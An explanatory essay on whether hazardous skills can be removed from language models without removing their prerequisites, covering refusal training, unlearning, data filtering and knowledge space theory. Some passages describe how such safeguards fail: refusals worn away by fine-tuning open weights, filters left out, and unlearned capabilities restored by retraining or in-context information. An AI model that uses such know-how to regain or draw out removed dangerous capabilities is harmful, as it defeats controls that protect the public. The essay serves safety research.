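# Can a hazardous skill be removed without removing the prerequisites it depends on?

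## The question and the argument that it cannot be done

An AI developer wants a model that can teach chemistry but cannot help anyone make a weapon. These goals conflict because dangerous expertise in chemistry, biology and computer security depends on knowledge that students, doctors and engineers also need. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A hazardous skill is an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Can a developer remove a hazardous skill from a model without removing any of its prerequisites?

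Developers have a practical reason to ask this question. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some researchers think developers can do better by reducing undesired abilities without harming desired ones. Rathi and Radford (2026) call this goal capability shaping in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has pursued it in its own research. Others think the goal rests on a misunderstanding. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by specialists in machine learning, law and policy, warns policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

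### Models, facts and skills

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, that produces text by predicting what comes next. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand. During pretraining, a program shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and gives the model broad knowledge. Developers use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen material, to make the model better at one subject or to shape how it answers.

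A model's weights stay fixed when people use it after training, but the model can still use any text supplied with a question, which is called in-context information. For example, a capable model can often play a card game that was absent from its training data if the prompt includes the rules.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers, where they can monitor users' requests and filter the model's responses. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model unmonitored or fine-tune it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Hazardous skills in today's closed models will therefore probably appear in open-weight models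 soon.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* explains that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in a model's weights, as one would in a database. A hazardous skill is also more than a single fact. That oxygen has atomic number 8 is a fact, whereas balancing a chemical equation is a skill that draws on facts about the elements, arithmetic, and a procedure for putting them together. This distinction is central to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that knowledge is typically localised, while capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge working together and so spread more widely through the weights. A developer can list forbidden facts, but it is much harder to tie a forbidden skill to particular sentences in the training data.

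A skill also differs from the willingness to use it. A mathematics teacher who declines to do a pupil's homework still knows algebra. The *Singapore Consensus* makes this distinction between capabilities and propensities, and notes that some evaluators test versions of a model without its trained refusals to see what it can do. Even then, the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, so a failed attempt to draw a skill out of a model is weak evidence that the skill is absent.

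### Three things "removed" can mean

People say that a model has lost a skill in at least three quite different situations.

Often the model merely declines to answer hazardous questions. A developer can fine-tune it on examples of refusal or wrap it in a filter that blocks certain questions and answers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) presents an unusually explicit version of this approach. Its method deliberately leaves the knowledge in the weights and trains the model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker is present and to refuse otherwise. The operator's software, which users cannot write to, controls the marker.

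Even when the developer controls the whole system, a model can't always tell which requests to decline. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that many questions are harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why, and a model usually has only the user's word for that. The paper proposes verifying users and giving them access by category. This works for a model on a company's servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filter, and further fine-tuning can gradually remove the refusals.

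A stronger claim is that the model once had the skill and no longer does. Unlearning methods aim for this by changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. The result is hard to tell apart from refusal, because a model that fails every question on a test may have lost the knowledge or may only have learned to fail the questions. Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning by fine-tuning or simple adjustments of the weights typically masks a capability and leaves the underlying mechanism largely intact. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) makes the same criticism of current methods and adds that later training can restore the knowledge, even when the new training material is unrelated to it.

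The strongest claim is that the model never learned the skill. A developer making this claim relies on data filtering, which keeps chosen material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents about dual-use biology from a body of text and trained models from scratch on the rest. Rathi and Radford used a harmless stand-in for the same problem and tried to build models that lack medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology. In the terms used for such experiments, medicine is the forget domain, everything the model should keep is the retain domain, and biology, the part of the retain domain closest to medicine, is an adjacent domain.

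Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, observe that no unlearning method can leave a model with less of some knowledge than a model that never trained on it. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a telephone number that a model may produce without having trained on it. Even if every document containing the number is deleted before training, the model may still produce it because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. Leaving data out also requires the developer to decide what to cut before training starts, and changing that decision later requires a new training run.

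Nobody disputes that a model can decline a hazardous request while keeping all its knowledge and teaching chemistry as before. The dispute is over the two stronger claims, where a short argument seems to show that what the developer wants is impossible.

### The argument and its form

A prerequisite of a skill is knowledge, or another skill, that everyone needs to master it. Mathematical psychologists have an exact definition, but this one is enough to state the argument.

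1. The hazardous skill depends on prerequisites.
2. Legitimate work needs the same prerequisites.
3. Whoever has all the prerequisites can gain the skill cheaply.

Therefore, lasting removal of the hazardous skill must take prerequisites away, and legitimate work with them.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* comes close to stating the full argument that a hazardous skill cannot be removed without removing its prerequisites. It gives the example of the high-school chemistry curriculum, which, taken together, contains enough for someone to derive dangerous information. The paper concludes that deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would probably go too far.

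The argument is valid once "lasting" is defined, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Let *c*(*M*) be the amount of data, training or help a model *M* needs to gain the skill, and let *B* be the most that the people the developer worries about can provide. A removal lasts if *c*(*M*) is greater than *B*. Premise 3 then means that if *M* has every prerequisite, *c*(*M*) is at most *B*. If the skill has been lastingly removed from a model, its *c*(*M*) exceeds *B*, so by premise 3 it must lack at least one prerequisite. By premise 2, some legitimate work needs that prerequisite, so the model cannot do that work.

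That proof did not use premise 1. The premise guarantees that removing a prerequisite also removes the skill that depends on it. Without this premise, a developer might give up the chemistry lesson and still be left with the hazardous skill.

The argument also shows only that some legitimate ability must be lost, and leaves open how much. This damage is called collateral loss. If the missing prerequisite is a narrow technique that a few specialists use twice a year, most developers would accept the loss. If it is the idea of a chemical reaction, the model is useless for teaching chemistry.

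### Why the third premise carries the weight

Suppose only premises 1 and 2 are true. Integration by parts, a technique from school calculus, depends on the product rule and the idea of an antiderivative, and engineers need both for other purposes. This doesn't mean that a pupil who knows both must also know integration by parts. In every calculus class, many pupils know both but not the technique the week before they learn it. If people can have the prerequisites without the skill, a developer can at least hope to build a model that does too.

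The difficulty is that integration by parts follows from the product rule in two steps. The product rule is (*uv*)′ = *u*′*v* + *uv*′, and integrating both sides and rearranging gives ∫*uv*′ = *uv* − ∫*u*′*v*. A good pupil could find this alone in an afternoon. Keeping the technique from someone who knows the product rule is therefore hopeless, for the reason given in premise 3.

In other subjects, knowing the prerequisites is not enough. A pupil who understands treaties, calendars and the map of Europe still cannot work out that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648, though they can learn it easily once someone tells them. A pupil who has all the prerequisites for a beginner's French course may still need years of practice to become fluent. So premise 3 holds for some skills and fails for others, and the general point that knowledge is connected doesn't show which kind a given hazardous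 skill is.

### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 fails if the skill can be learned without its supposed prerequisites. Many pupils can apply the quadratic formula without being able to complete the square, the method used to derive it. The dependence is then only typical, in that most courses teach one before the other. Language models don't learn from text in the order a school would teach it, so they may well have advanced skills without the prerequisites a teacher would expect. This would not help a developer much, because the proof does not use premise 1 and a skill that survives the loss of its prerequisites is harder to remove.

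Premise 2 fails if even one prerequisite serves the hazardous skill and has no legitimate use, because the developer can remove that prerequisite and keep the rest. Wybitul suggests that experts can sometimes break dangerous expertise into components of differing risk, but concedes that some of it might break down into concepts that are all essential for harmless work.

Two papers from October 2026 describe entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a network. This is different from a shared prerequisite, so the papers do not settle premise 2 in the sceptic's favour, though they may appear to. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* holds that the same weights encode legitimate academic competence and dangerous capability. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* adds that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary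 and lines of reasoning, so the effects of careless changes to the weights spread and damage knowledge of harmless science. But Dutch and German may well overlap inside a model too, and a person can speak either without the other. Entanglement makes it hard to remove a skill cleanly after training, but it is much less of an obstacle to keeping the skill out from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* itself proposes gathering hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the model and detaching them before release, which would make little sense if the sharing were unavoidable.

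Premise 3 fails if the final step from the prerequisites to the skill is hard, because the skill needs long practice or a lot of information that nobody can derive and few people can supply. The literature is divided on this point. Barez and colleagues say that models may rebuild a lost capability by recombining the benign knowledge they keep, and Shumailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a toy example about cats, tigers and zebras. Both argue that this could happen, but neither estimates how much effort it would take.

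Some experiments that measured how much training it takes to restore removed knowledge found that it takes a lot. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. These results are evidence against premise 3, at least for small models and for people who have to retrain them. They are not evidence about people who can put the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use it there.

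The effort required also depends on the learner. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. If so, premise 3 can be false for this year's model but true for a successor with the same prerequisites. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that researchers do not yet understand which types of capability can be controlled by curating training data.

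The argument also fails if premises 2 and 3 rely on different lists of prerequisites, which is easy to miss because each premise can look fine by itself. If the list contains only reading, arithmetic and introductory science, legitimate work obviously needs all of it, but the hazardous skill may still take years to learn. Extending the list to everything short of the final step makes the skill easy to acquire almost by definition, but the added items may be things that no student or doctor ever uses.

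Integration by parts passes this test. The product rule and the antiderivative are enough to make the technique easy to recover, and engineers need both, so nobody can permanently remove it from a model that can still do an engineer's calculus. Whether any hazardous skill has a similar set of prerequisites is an empirical question, and answering it requires a stricter definition of a prerequisite than "the basics".

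## How knowledge space theory defines a prerequisite

Knowledge space theory, which comes from mathematical psychology, defines a prerequisite by what an examiner can infer about one ability from another. If everyone who can find the yield of a chemical reaction can also balance an equation, then balancing equations is a prerequisite of finding yields, whatever the reason for the pattern. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) founded the theory to improve the testing of students, but its definitions can also be used to work out what else a learner must lose when one skill is removed, and how much the learner must then relearn to get it back.

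The two founders objected to tests that reduce what a student knows to a single number. The SAT, an American college admission test, gives each student a multiple of ten between 200 and 800, and two students with the same score may know quite different things. For a sample of 37 types of algebra problem, Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, count 217 different sets of exactly 25 types that a student might have mastered. Knowledge space theory distinguishes between these sets, while an ordinary test would presumably give students with any of them the same mark.

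### Items, states and the surmise relation

An item is a type of problem, such as "balance a chemical equation", which an examiner can test with any of thousands of equations. The set of all items in a subject is its domain, *Q*. A learner's knowledge state, *K*, is the set of items in *Q* that the learner can solve at a given time, leaving aside careless errors and lucky guesses.

Many subsets of *Q* are not the state of any learner. A knowledge structure is a domain together with the collection 𝒦 of its possible states. By convention, 𝒦 contains the empty set ∅, for someone who can do nothing in the subject, and *Q* itself, for someone who can do everything.

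Here is a domain of six items from school chemistry, with dependences assumed for the sake of the example:

- *a*: read a formula
- *b*: use ratios
- *c*: balance an equation (needs *a*)
- *d*: convert mass to moles, the chemist's unit for counting particles (needs *a* and *b*)
- *e*: find a reaction's yield (needs *c* and *d*)
- *f*: prepare a dilution (needs *d*)

Six items have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, but only 12 respect the dependences. If *abd* is short for the set {*a*, *b*, *d*}, these 12 states are: ∅, *a*, *b*, *ab*, *ac*, *abc*, *abd*, *abcd*, *abdf*, *abcde*, *abcdf* and *abcdef*. The set *acd* is not a state because nobody in this imaginary class can convert mass to moles without using ratios.

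The surmise relation, written ≼, puts the dependences in one formula:

*p* ≼ *q* if and only if every state in 𝒦 that contains *q* also contains *p*.

In words, *p* ≼ *q* means that if someone has mastered *q*, we may surmise that they have mastered *p*. When *p* ≼ *q* and the two items are different, *p* is a prerequisite of *q*. The relation is transitive. In the example, *a* ≼ *c* and *c* ≼ *e*, so *a* ≼ *e*. It is also reflexive, since *p* ≼ *p* for every item. Mathematicians call a relation with these two properties a quasi-order.

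When *p* ≼ *q* and *q* ≼ *p* both hold for two different items, the items appear in exactly the same states. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990) say in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* that such items belong to a single "notion". If a hazardous skill and a legitimate one belonged to the same notion, nobody could have either without the other, so a developer would have to remove both to remove the hazardous one.

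To find the relation in a real subject, researchers can ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed *p* is practically certain to fail *q* too. Each "yes" eliminates every set that contains *q* but not *p*. A set of 24 high-school algebra problems has 16,777,216 subsets, and an expert's answers to 196 such questions left 949 possible states. Further questions, about students who had failed several problems at once, cut the number to 312. The expert spent about seven hours answering the questions.

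### From the relation to the states and back

A surmise relation determines the states. A set *K* is a state if and only if, for all items *p* and *q*, whenever *q* is in *K* and *p* ≼ *q*, *p* is also in *K*. A state therefore contains the prerequisites of every item in it.

A collection of states that comes from a surmise relation in this way is also closed under union and intersection. If *K* and *L* are states, so are *K* ∪ *L*, the set of items in either, and *K* ∩ *L*, the set of items in both. Any item in the union comes from *K* or *L*, and that state also contains the item's prerequisites. An item in the intersection has its prerequisites in both *K* and *L*, so they are in the intersection too. In the chemistry example, *ac* and *abd* have the union *abcd* and the intersection *a*, and both are on the list of 12.

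Conversely, Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937 that every collection of states closed under union and intersection comes from a quasi-order, and that the correspondence is one to one. For a finite domain, the argument starts with the intersection of all the states that contain an item *q*. This intersection is the smallest state containing *q*, and it consists of *q* and its prerequisites. Any set that contains the prerequisites of all its members is a union of these smallest states, so it must be in the collection. A list of possible states and a diagram of prerequisites therefore contain the same information, as long as the states are closed under both union and intersection.

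Closure under union is the easier of the two assumptions to believe. Falmagne and colleagues imagine a group of people who talk to one another for a long time. One of them might eventually learn everything that anyone in the group knows, so the structure should have a state for that person. The researchers concede that the assumption can fail in extreme cases, since no mathematician is likely to master everything known by two world-class colleagues in different fields.

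Closure under intersection has no comparable justification, because there need not be a pupil who knows exactly what two other pupils both know. Doignon and Falmagne write that this condition "does not make good pedagogical sense". They therefore require only closure under union, and call a structure that has it a knowledge space.

### Learning spaces and fringes

Most later work uses learning spaces, which are knowledge spaces that satisfy two axioms. Falmagne (2008), in *Projections of a Learning Space*, calls these axioms learning smoothness and learning consistency.

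Smoothness means that if *K* and *L* are states and *K* ⊂ *L*, there is a chain of states *K* = *K*₀ ⊂ *K*₁ ⊂ … ⊂ *K*ₙ = *L* in which each state has exactly one more item than the one before. A learner can therefore get from a smaller state to a larger one that contains it by mastering items one at a time.

Consistency means that if *K* ⊂ *L* are states and *K* ∪ {*q*} is a state, then *L* ∪ {*q*} is also a state. In other words, knowing more never stops anyone from learning something new.

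Together the axioms imply closure under union, meaning that for any states *K* and *L*, *K* ∪ *L* is also a state. By smoothness, someone who knows nothing can reach *L* by learning its items in some order. If a person in state *K* learns the same items in the same order, skipping those already known, consistency guarantees that each addition gives another state. The last of these states is *K* ∪ *L*.

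*On Verifying and Engineering the Well-gradedness of a Union-closed Family* (Eppstein, Falmagne and Uzun, 2007) mentions other names for a learning space, including "antimatroid", from combinatorics, and "well-graded knowledge space". The definition of an antimatroid is more useful for thinking about removal. An antimatroid is a finite knowledge space in which every state except ∅ contains at least one item whose removal leaves a state. So in a learning space, a learner who knows at least one item could always lack one of them and still know the rest. Which items could be lacking in this way depends on the learner's state.

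The inner fringe of a state *K* is the set of items *q* in *K* for which *K* \ {*q*}, meaning *K* without *q*, is also a state. Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues, in *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, describe these items as the "high points" of a student's competence. The outer fringe of *K* is the set of items *q* outside *K* for which *K* ∪ {*q*} is a state. These are the items the student is ready to learn next.

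A pupil in state *abcd* has the inner fringe {*c*, *d*} and the outer fringe {*e*, *f*}. Reading formulas is not in the inner fringe, because two other things the pupil can do depend on it. In a learning space, the two fringes together identify the state completely (the Fringe Theorem). Reports to teachers can therefore be short. For one beginning algebra student, nine items in the outer fringe and five in the inner fringe were enough to specify a state of 134 items.

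### Taking an item away

Suppose a learner can do all six chemistry items, and *e*, finding a reaction's yield, must be removed. Doignon and Falmagne wrote about learning, so using their structures to guide removal means applying them in reverse. The definitions allow this as long as the learner ends up in one of the 12 knowledge states.

Item *e* is in the inner fringe of state *abcdef*, so it can be removed without removing any other item. This leaves the learner in state *abcdf*. But the outer fringe of *abcdf* is {*e*}, so the learner can regain the skill in one step of learning.

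Moving *e* further away requires removing one of its prerequisites too. Removing *c* as well leaves *abdf*. The learner must then relearn how to balance equations before relearning how to find yields, so *e* is two steps away and one other item is lost. Removing *d* instead also puts *e* two steps away, but *f* depends on *d*, so two other items are lost. The table lists these options and some harsher ones.

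| Items taken away | State left | Lost besides *e* | Steps back to *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | *abcdf* | nothing | 1 |
| *c*, *e* | *abdf* | *c* | 2 |
| *d*, *e*, *f* | *abc* | *d*, *f* | 2 |
| *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* | *ab* | *c*, *d*, *f* | 3 |
| *b*, *d*, *e*, *f* | *ac* | *b*, *d*, *f* | 3 |
| *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* | *b* | *a*, *c*, *d*, *f* | 4 |
| all six | ∅ | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *f* | 5 |

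Someone who loses *c* also loses *e*, because no state contains *e* without *c*, but someone who loses *e* can keep *c*, *d* and everything below them. So premise 1 of the impossibility argument, that the hazardous skill has prerequisites, is not by itself an obstacle to removing the skill.

The other lesson, less welcome to a developer, is that a skill removed alone can always be the next one learned. If *S* and *S* \ {*e*} are both states, adding *e* to *S* \ {*e*} gives *S*, so *e* is by definition in the outer fringe of *S* \ {*e*}. By the consistency axiom, an item in the outer fringe of *K* is also in the outer fringe of every larger state that lacks it. A learner who has lost only *e* and goes on to study more chemistry therefore stays one step away from *e*.

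Adding steps back to *e* also increases the collateral loss, counted in items. The number of steps is one more than the number of *e*'s missing prerequisites, and each missing prerequisite is a lost item. The loss also includes bystanders, which are items that *e* does not need but that share a missing prerequisite with it. In the example, *f* is a bystander whenever *d* is removed. Collateral loss is therefore at least the number of steps minus one, and equals it only when there are no bystanders. A developer who has to give up a prerequisite should look for one like *c*, which few other items depend on.

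In these counts, each item is one step, however much work it takes to learn. Integration by parts and fluent French can each be one item. So a removed skill being one step away doesn't establish premise 3, that the step takes little work. Students using ALEKS, teaching software that grew out of the theory, learn about 93% of the outer-fringe items they attempt, but those items are small (ALEKS divides beginning algebra into about 650) and the software teaches them.

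The number of steps also depends on which items are listed. Falmagne proved that if items are deleted from the domain of a learning space, the reduced states still form a learning space. Deleting *c* and *d* from the chemistry list leaves seven states: ∅, *a*, *b*, *ab*, *abe*, *abf* and *abef*. Someone who can read formulas and use ratios is three steps from *e* in the longer list but one step from it in the shorter list, so distances can be meaningfully compared only within one list.

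### When there is more than one route

A surmise relation gives every item a single set of prerequisites, which is often wrong because many items can be solved in more than one way. Falmagne and colleagues point out that a student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns might do it with determinants, by inverting a matrix, or by adding and subtracting the equations. Nobody can tell from the correct solution which of these methods the student knows. In their working example, a pupil who can find 30% of 34 must be able to multiply either whole numbers or fractions, but not necessarily both.

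Doignon and Falmagne, in *Surmise Systems*, handle such cases by allowing an item more than one possible learning history. A surmise system assigns to each item *q* a collection σ(*q*) of sets called clauses. Each clause contains *q* together with everything needed along one route to it. If a clause for *q* contains another item, it must also contain some clause for that item, so that the route has no gaps. And no clause for *q* may lie inside another clause for *q*, since the larger one would list things that the route does not need. The states are then given by this rule:

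*K* is a state if and only if, for every *q* in *K*, at least one clause in σ(*q*) is a subset of *K*.

A learner who can do something has completed at least one route to it. Doignon and Falmagne extended Birkhoff's correspondence by proving that knowledge spaces and systems of this kind match one to one, at least for finite domains. Closure under union is therefore exactly the part of the original theory that still holds when items can have alternative prerequisites.

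Adding a seventh item, *g*, to the chemistry list shows how closure under intersection can fail. Item *g* is the ability to scale up a known result from a table, which needs only *b*. If the table shows that 4 grams of hydrogen give 36 grams of water, a pupil who can use ratios can work out that 10 grams give 90 without balancing an equation. Item *e* now has two clauses, *abcde* and *beg*. Their intersection, *be*, is not a state, because someone who can only use ratios has completed neither route to *e*.

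With the second route, *abdefg* is a state, so a learner who has all seven items can lose *c* without losing *e*. If a developer removes both *e* and *c*, the learner is in *abdfg* and still only one step from *e*, by way of the table. Removing *c*, the ability to balance equations, therefore leaves the learner no further from *e* than removing *e* alone.

In general, *e* is in the outer fringe of a state *K* that lacks it exactly when *K* contains the rest of some clause for *e*. To keep it out of the outer fringe, the missing items must include at least one item besides *e* from every clause. The number of steps back is the smallest number of items missing from any clause. In the chemistry example, a developer could remove *c* and *g*, which puts *e* two steps away but removes two other items instead of one. Or the developer could remove *b*, which both routes share, and lose *d*, *f* and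 *g* along with it. Blocking routes separately requires finding every one, so removing something they share is more reliable, but items that many routes share tend to be basic.

Discovering an alternative route to an item can also remove some of its prerequisites, but it can't add any, because a prerequisite must be on every route. Item *e* has four prerequisites in the six-item list but only one, *b*, in the seven-item list. An expert who says that a skill is impossible without some technique is therefore claiming to know every route to that skill.

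Alternative prerequisites are too common to leave out for simplicity. The designers of ALEKS first built its structures from questions about pairs of items, which yield a single set of prerequisites for each item. They then used students' results to check whether failing both of two items meant failing a third. According to Doignon and Falmagne, this second round eliminated 99% of the false states left by the first, in domains of several hundred items.

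### Skills behind the items

So far, "item" has meant both a question on a test and something a person knows how to do. Competence-based versions of the theory separate the two. Falmagne and colleagues assume a set *S* of skills that nobody observes directly, and assign to each item the sets of skills that are enough to solve it. They call each of these sets a competency. A person with the skills *M* ⊆ *S* can solve exactly those items that have at least one competency contained in *M*. Each possible state is the set of items that a person can solve with some *M*. Later authors call the assignment of competencies to items a skill map or, when an item can have several, a skill multimap.

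Klaus Korossy's version of the theory relates items to competencies through two functions. The interpretation function gives the competencies an item requires, and the representation function gives the items that a person with only a given set of competencies can solve. The competencies may have prerequisites among themselves. In *Applying Competence Prerequisite Structures for eLearning and Skill Management*, Hockemeyer, Conlan and colleagues use this version to personalise online courses. They also distinguish what an item tests from what it merely requires. For example, a question on dividing fractions is meant to test whether a pupil knows to turn the second fraction upside down, but a pupil who knows this and cannot multiply fractions will fail it too.

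Separating skills from items shows that mastering two items together can guarantee mastery of a third, even when neither does so alone. Learning spaces exclude this possibility, which is the one that matters most for the impossibility argument. Falmagne and colleagues describe an abstract case with three items and four skills, which can be illustrated with music. Playing the piano from a score takes reading notation and playing the piano. Improvising on the violin takes playing the violin and improvising. Playing the violin from a score takes reading notation and playing the violin. Anyone who can do the first two has all four skills and can therefore do the third, so no state contains the first two items without the third.

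Playing the violin from a score is not a prerequisite of playing the piano from a score or of improvising on the violin, since people can do either without it. But anyone who can do both can already play the violin from a score without further learning, so they can't lose that ability and keep the other two. The rule that loss spreads only upward, from a prerequisite to the skills that depend on it, fails here because it requires closure under union, which this structure lacks.

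When every item has just one competency, a developer can remove *e* alone only if *e* requires some skill that none of the kept items requires. Otherwise, a learner who can solve the kept items has every skill that *e* requires and can solve *e* too. In the chemistry example, finding a yield may take a skill of its own, such as seeing how to chain the two calculations, or it may take only balancing equations and converting masses. If it takes only those two things, *abcd* and *abcdf* are not states, only ten of the 12 remain, and a learner who has mastered every item cannot lose *e* without also losing *c* or *d*.

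This is the most extreme form of premise 3, in which the recombining that Barez and colleagues fear takes no effort. Under the skill map, a sceptic would have to establish that the hazardous skill has no component of its own. The violin example oversimplifies this a little, because a pianist who improvises on the violin would probably still need a few weeks to learn to play it from a score, and a critic could say that what the pianist learns in those weeks is the missing skill.

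Falmagne and colleagues did not see their example as a serious problem. They kept closure under union and accepted that some states in a knowledge space might be "fictitious", meaning that no person could ever be in them. A few unused states do no harm in a description of students, but they matter for removal because the state a developer wants, with every legitimate skill present and the hazardous one absent, could be fictitious. Its presence in a knowledge space is therefore not evidence that anyone can reach it.

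Mathematicians have since looked for conditions under which a skill multimap gives a knowledge space. *The language of pre-topology in knowledge spaces* proves that it does if every competency for an item contains a skill that is enough on its own to solve the item.

Few complicated abilities satisfy the condition in this 2021 paper, and playing the violin from a score does not. So we have to check case by case whether a removable state exists.

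### Careless errors and lucky guesses

A pupil who can balance equations may still make a careless mistake, and one who can't may guess the right answer. The theory therefore uses probabilities to relate mastery to answers. Each item *q* has a careless-error probability β, the chance that someone who has mastered it answers wrongly, and a lucky-guess probability η, the chance that someone who has not mastered it answers correctly. Each state *K* has a probability *p*(*K*), the share of the population in that state. The model treats answers to different items as independent given the state, so the probability of a pattern of answers given the state is a product with one factor per item. For an item in the state, the factor is 1 − β if the answer is correct and β if it is wrong. For an item outside the state, the factor is η if the answer is correct and 1 − η if it is wrong.

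Suppose a pupil gets *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* right and *c* and *f* wrong. No state in the six-item example matches these answers, because *e* needs *c*. Let the probability of a slip, β, be 0.1 for every item and the probability of a lucky guess, η, be 0.25, as on a test with four options per question. If the pupil's true state is *abd*, the probability of these answers is 0.9³ × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.103. If it is *abcde*, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.049. If both states are equally common, the pupil is about twice as likely to have guessed *e* as to have slipped on *c*.

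If the pupil writes out the answers instead, η falls to 0.01. The probability of the guess becomes about 0.007 and that of the slip about 0.065, so the slip is about nine times as likely. The same six answers therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the pupil can find a yield, depending on the format of the test. Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple choice for this reason, and ALEKS rarely uses it.

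Allowing for errors makes it harder to refute a claim that *c* is a prerequisite of *e*. If one pupil seems able to do *e* without *c*, the claim may still be true, because the pupil may have slipped. The pattern counts against the claim only if it appears across many learners, more often than plausible error rates allow.

### What the relation leaves out

Items are all-or-nothing, so a learner either can or cannot find a yield, and the theory doesn't represent doing it slowly or with help. Falmagne and colleagues reply that an examiner can always split an item, for example into a correct answer within 30 seconds and a correct answer within a minute. One could likewise separate finding a yield unaided from finding it with a worked example at hand. This works, but every added item doubles the number of subsets to consider. *A note on knowledge structures delineated by fuzzy skill multimaps*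 (2021) instead treats skills as a matter of degree, and the resulting structures need not be knowledge spaces.

A more serious limit is that the surmise relation describes a population of learners. Falmagne and colleagues define a possible state as one that could characterise some individual in the population being studied. If the population changes, say from American schoolchildren to self-taught adults, the states may change too. It is a separate question whether language models belong to any population with a known surmise relation.

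Even within one population, *p* ≼ *q* can hold for different reasons. Sometimes the dependence is logical, because doing *q* includes doing *p*. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, give the example of finding a line's equation from its graph, which involves identifying its slope and intercept. They add that other dependences merely reflect the order in which a curriculum teaches things, which makes them typical rather than logical. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, takes its prerequisites from New York State's mathematics standards, which may well include both kinds.

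Typical dependences can look odd. In a ten-item sample from ALEKS, a student can reach drawing a line from its equation by two routes, and one of them includes multiplying two binomials, which nobody needs to do to draw a line. Presumably students who have reached line drawing in the course have usually covered multiplying binomials too.

Steiner and Hochweber's results are some evidence that task descriptions don't reveal the whole prerequisite relation. They asked six language models which items a pupil was ready to learn next, in four topics on linear functions from a Swiss secondary-school project. The models named exactly the right set in 61.3% of responses when given only the descriptions, and in 96.3% when also given the prerequisite relation. The models may have missed dependences that a good teacher would have seen in the descriptions, so the gap is at best a rough sign of how much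 of the relation is convention.

A developer needs a causal dependence, where taking *p* away would take *q* away or make it harder to regain. Removing *p* takes *q* away only if the learner needs *p* to keep doing *q*, and it makes *q* harder to regain only if the learner needs *p* to relearn *q*. A prerequisite may be needed for learning but not for performance, just as a mason needs scaffolding to build an arch but not to keep it standing.

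A surmise relation does not establish either of these. Falmagne and colleagues give an example. A student who can name five of the nine Supreme Court justices almost certainly knows who the vice president is, so by the definition, knowing the vice president's name is a prerequisite for naming the justices. But a student who forgot the vice president's name would still remember the justices.

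## What research on learning shows about prerequisites in chemistry, biology and computing

Education researchers have tested millions of students to find out in what order people learn science, mathematics and programming. They have good evidence that students tend to learn some things before others, but much less evidence that they must learn them in that order. This matters for removal because, if students only tend to learn one thing first, a learner who loses it may keep everything that usually comes afterwards. For example, people usually learn the vice president's name before the names of the Supreme Court justices, but someone who forgets the vice president's name can still name the justices.

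### Three senses of "prerequisite"

Subtraction is a logical prerequisite for long division, because doing long division involves subtracting. Telling the time is a typical prerequisite, because pupils usually learn it first, though long division doesn't require it. A pupil who doesn't know the times tables by heart can do long division by repeated addition, but will probably take much longer to learn the method. If so, the tables are a causal prerequisite, meaning that having or lacking them changes how easily a pupil gains or keeps the skill.

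Researchers need different evidence for each sense of "prerequisite". To find logical prerequisites, they can work through a task step by step without testing any students. To find typical prerequisites, they test many students and check whether nearly all of those who have the later skill also have the earlier one. To find causal prerequisites, they have to run an experiment, such as teaching the times tables to a random half of a class and seeing whether that half learns long division faster.

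Subtraction is a prerequisite of long division in all three senses. So when researchers find a typical prerequisite, it may also be a causal one, but they can't tell from the test results alone.

### What a learning progression is

Much of the research on the order in which students learn science at school concerns learning progressions. The US National Research Council's *Taking Science to School* (2007) defined these as descriptions of "successively more sophisticated ways of thinking about a topic" that can follow one another over a long period of learning. A progression is a claim about how understanding grows, so researchers can test it and find it wrong, whereas a curriculum is a decision about what to teach and when.

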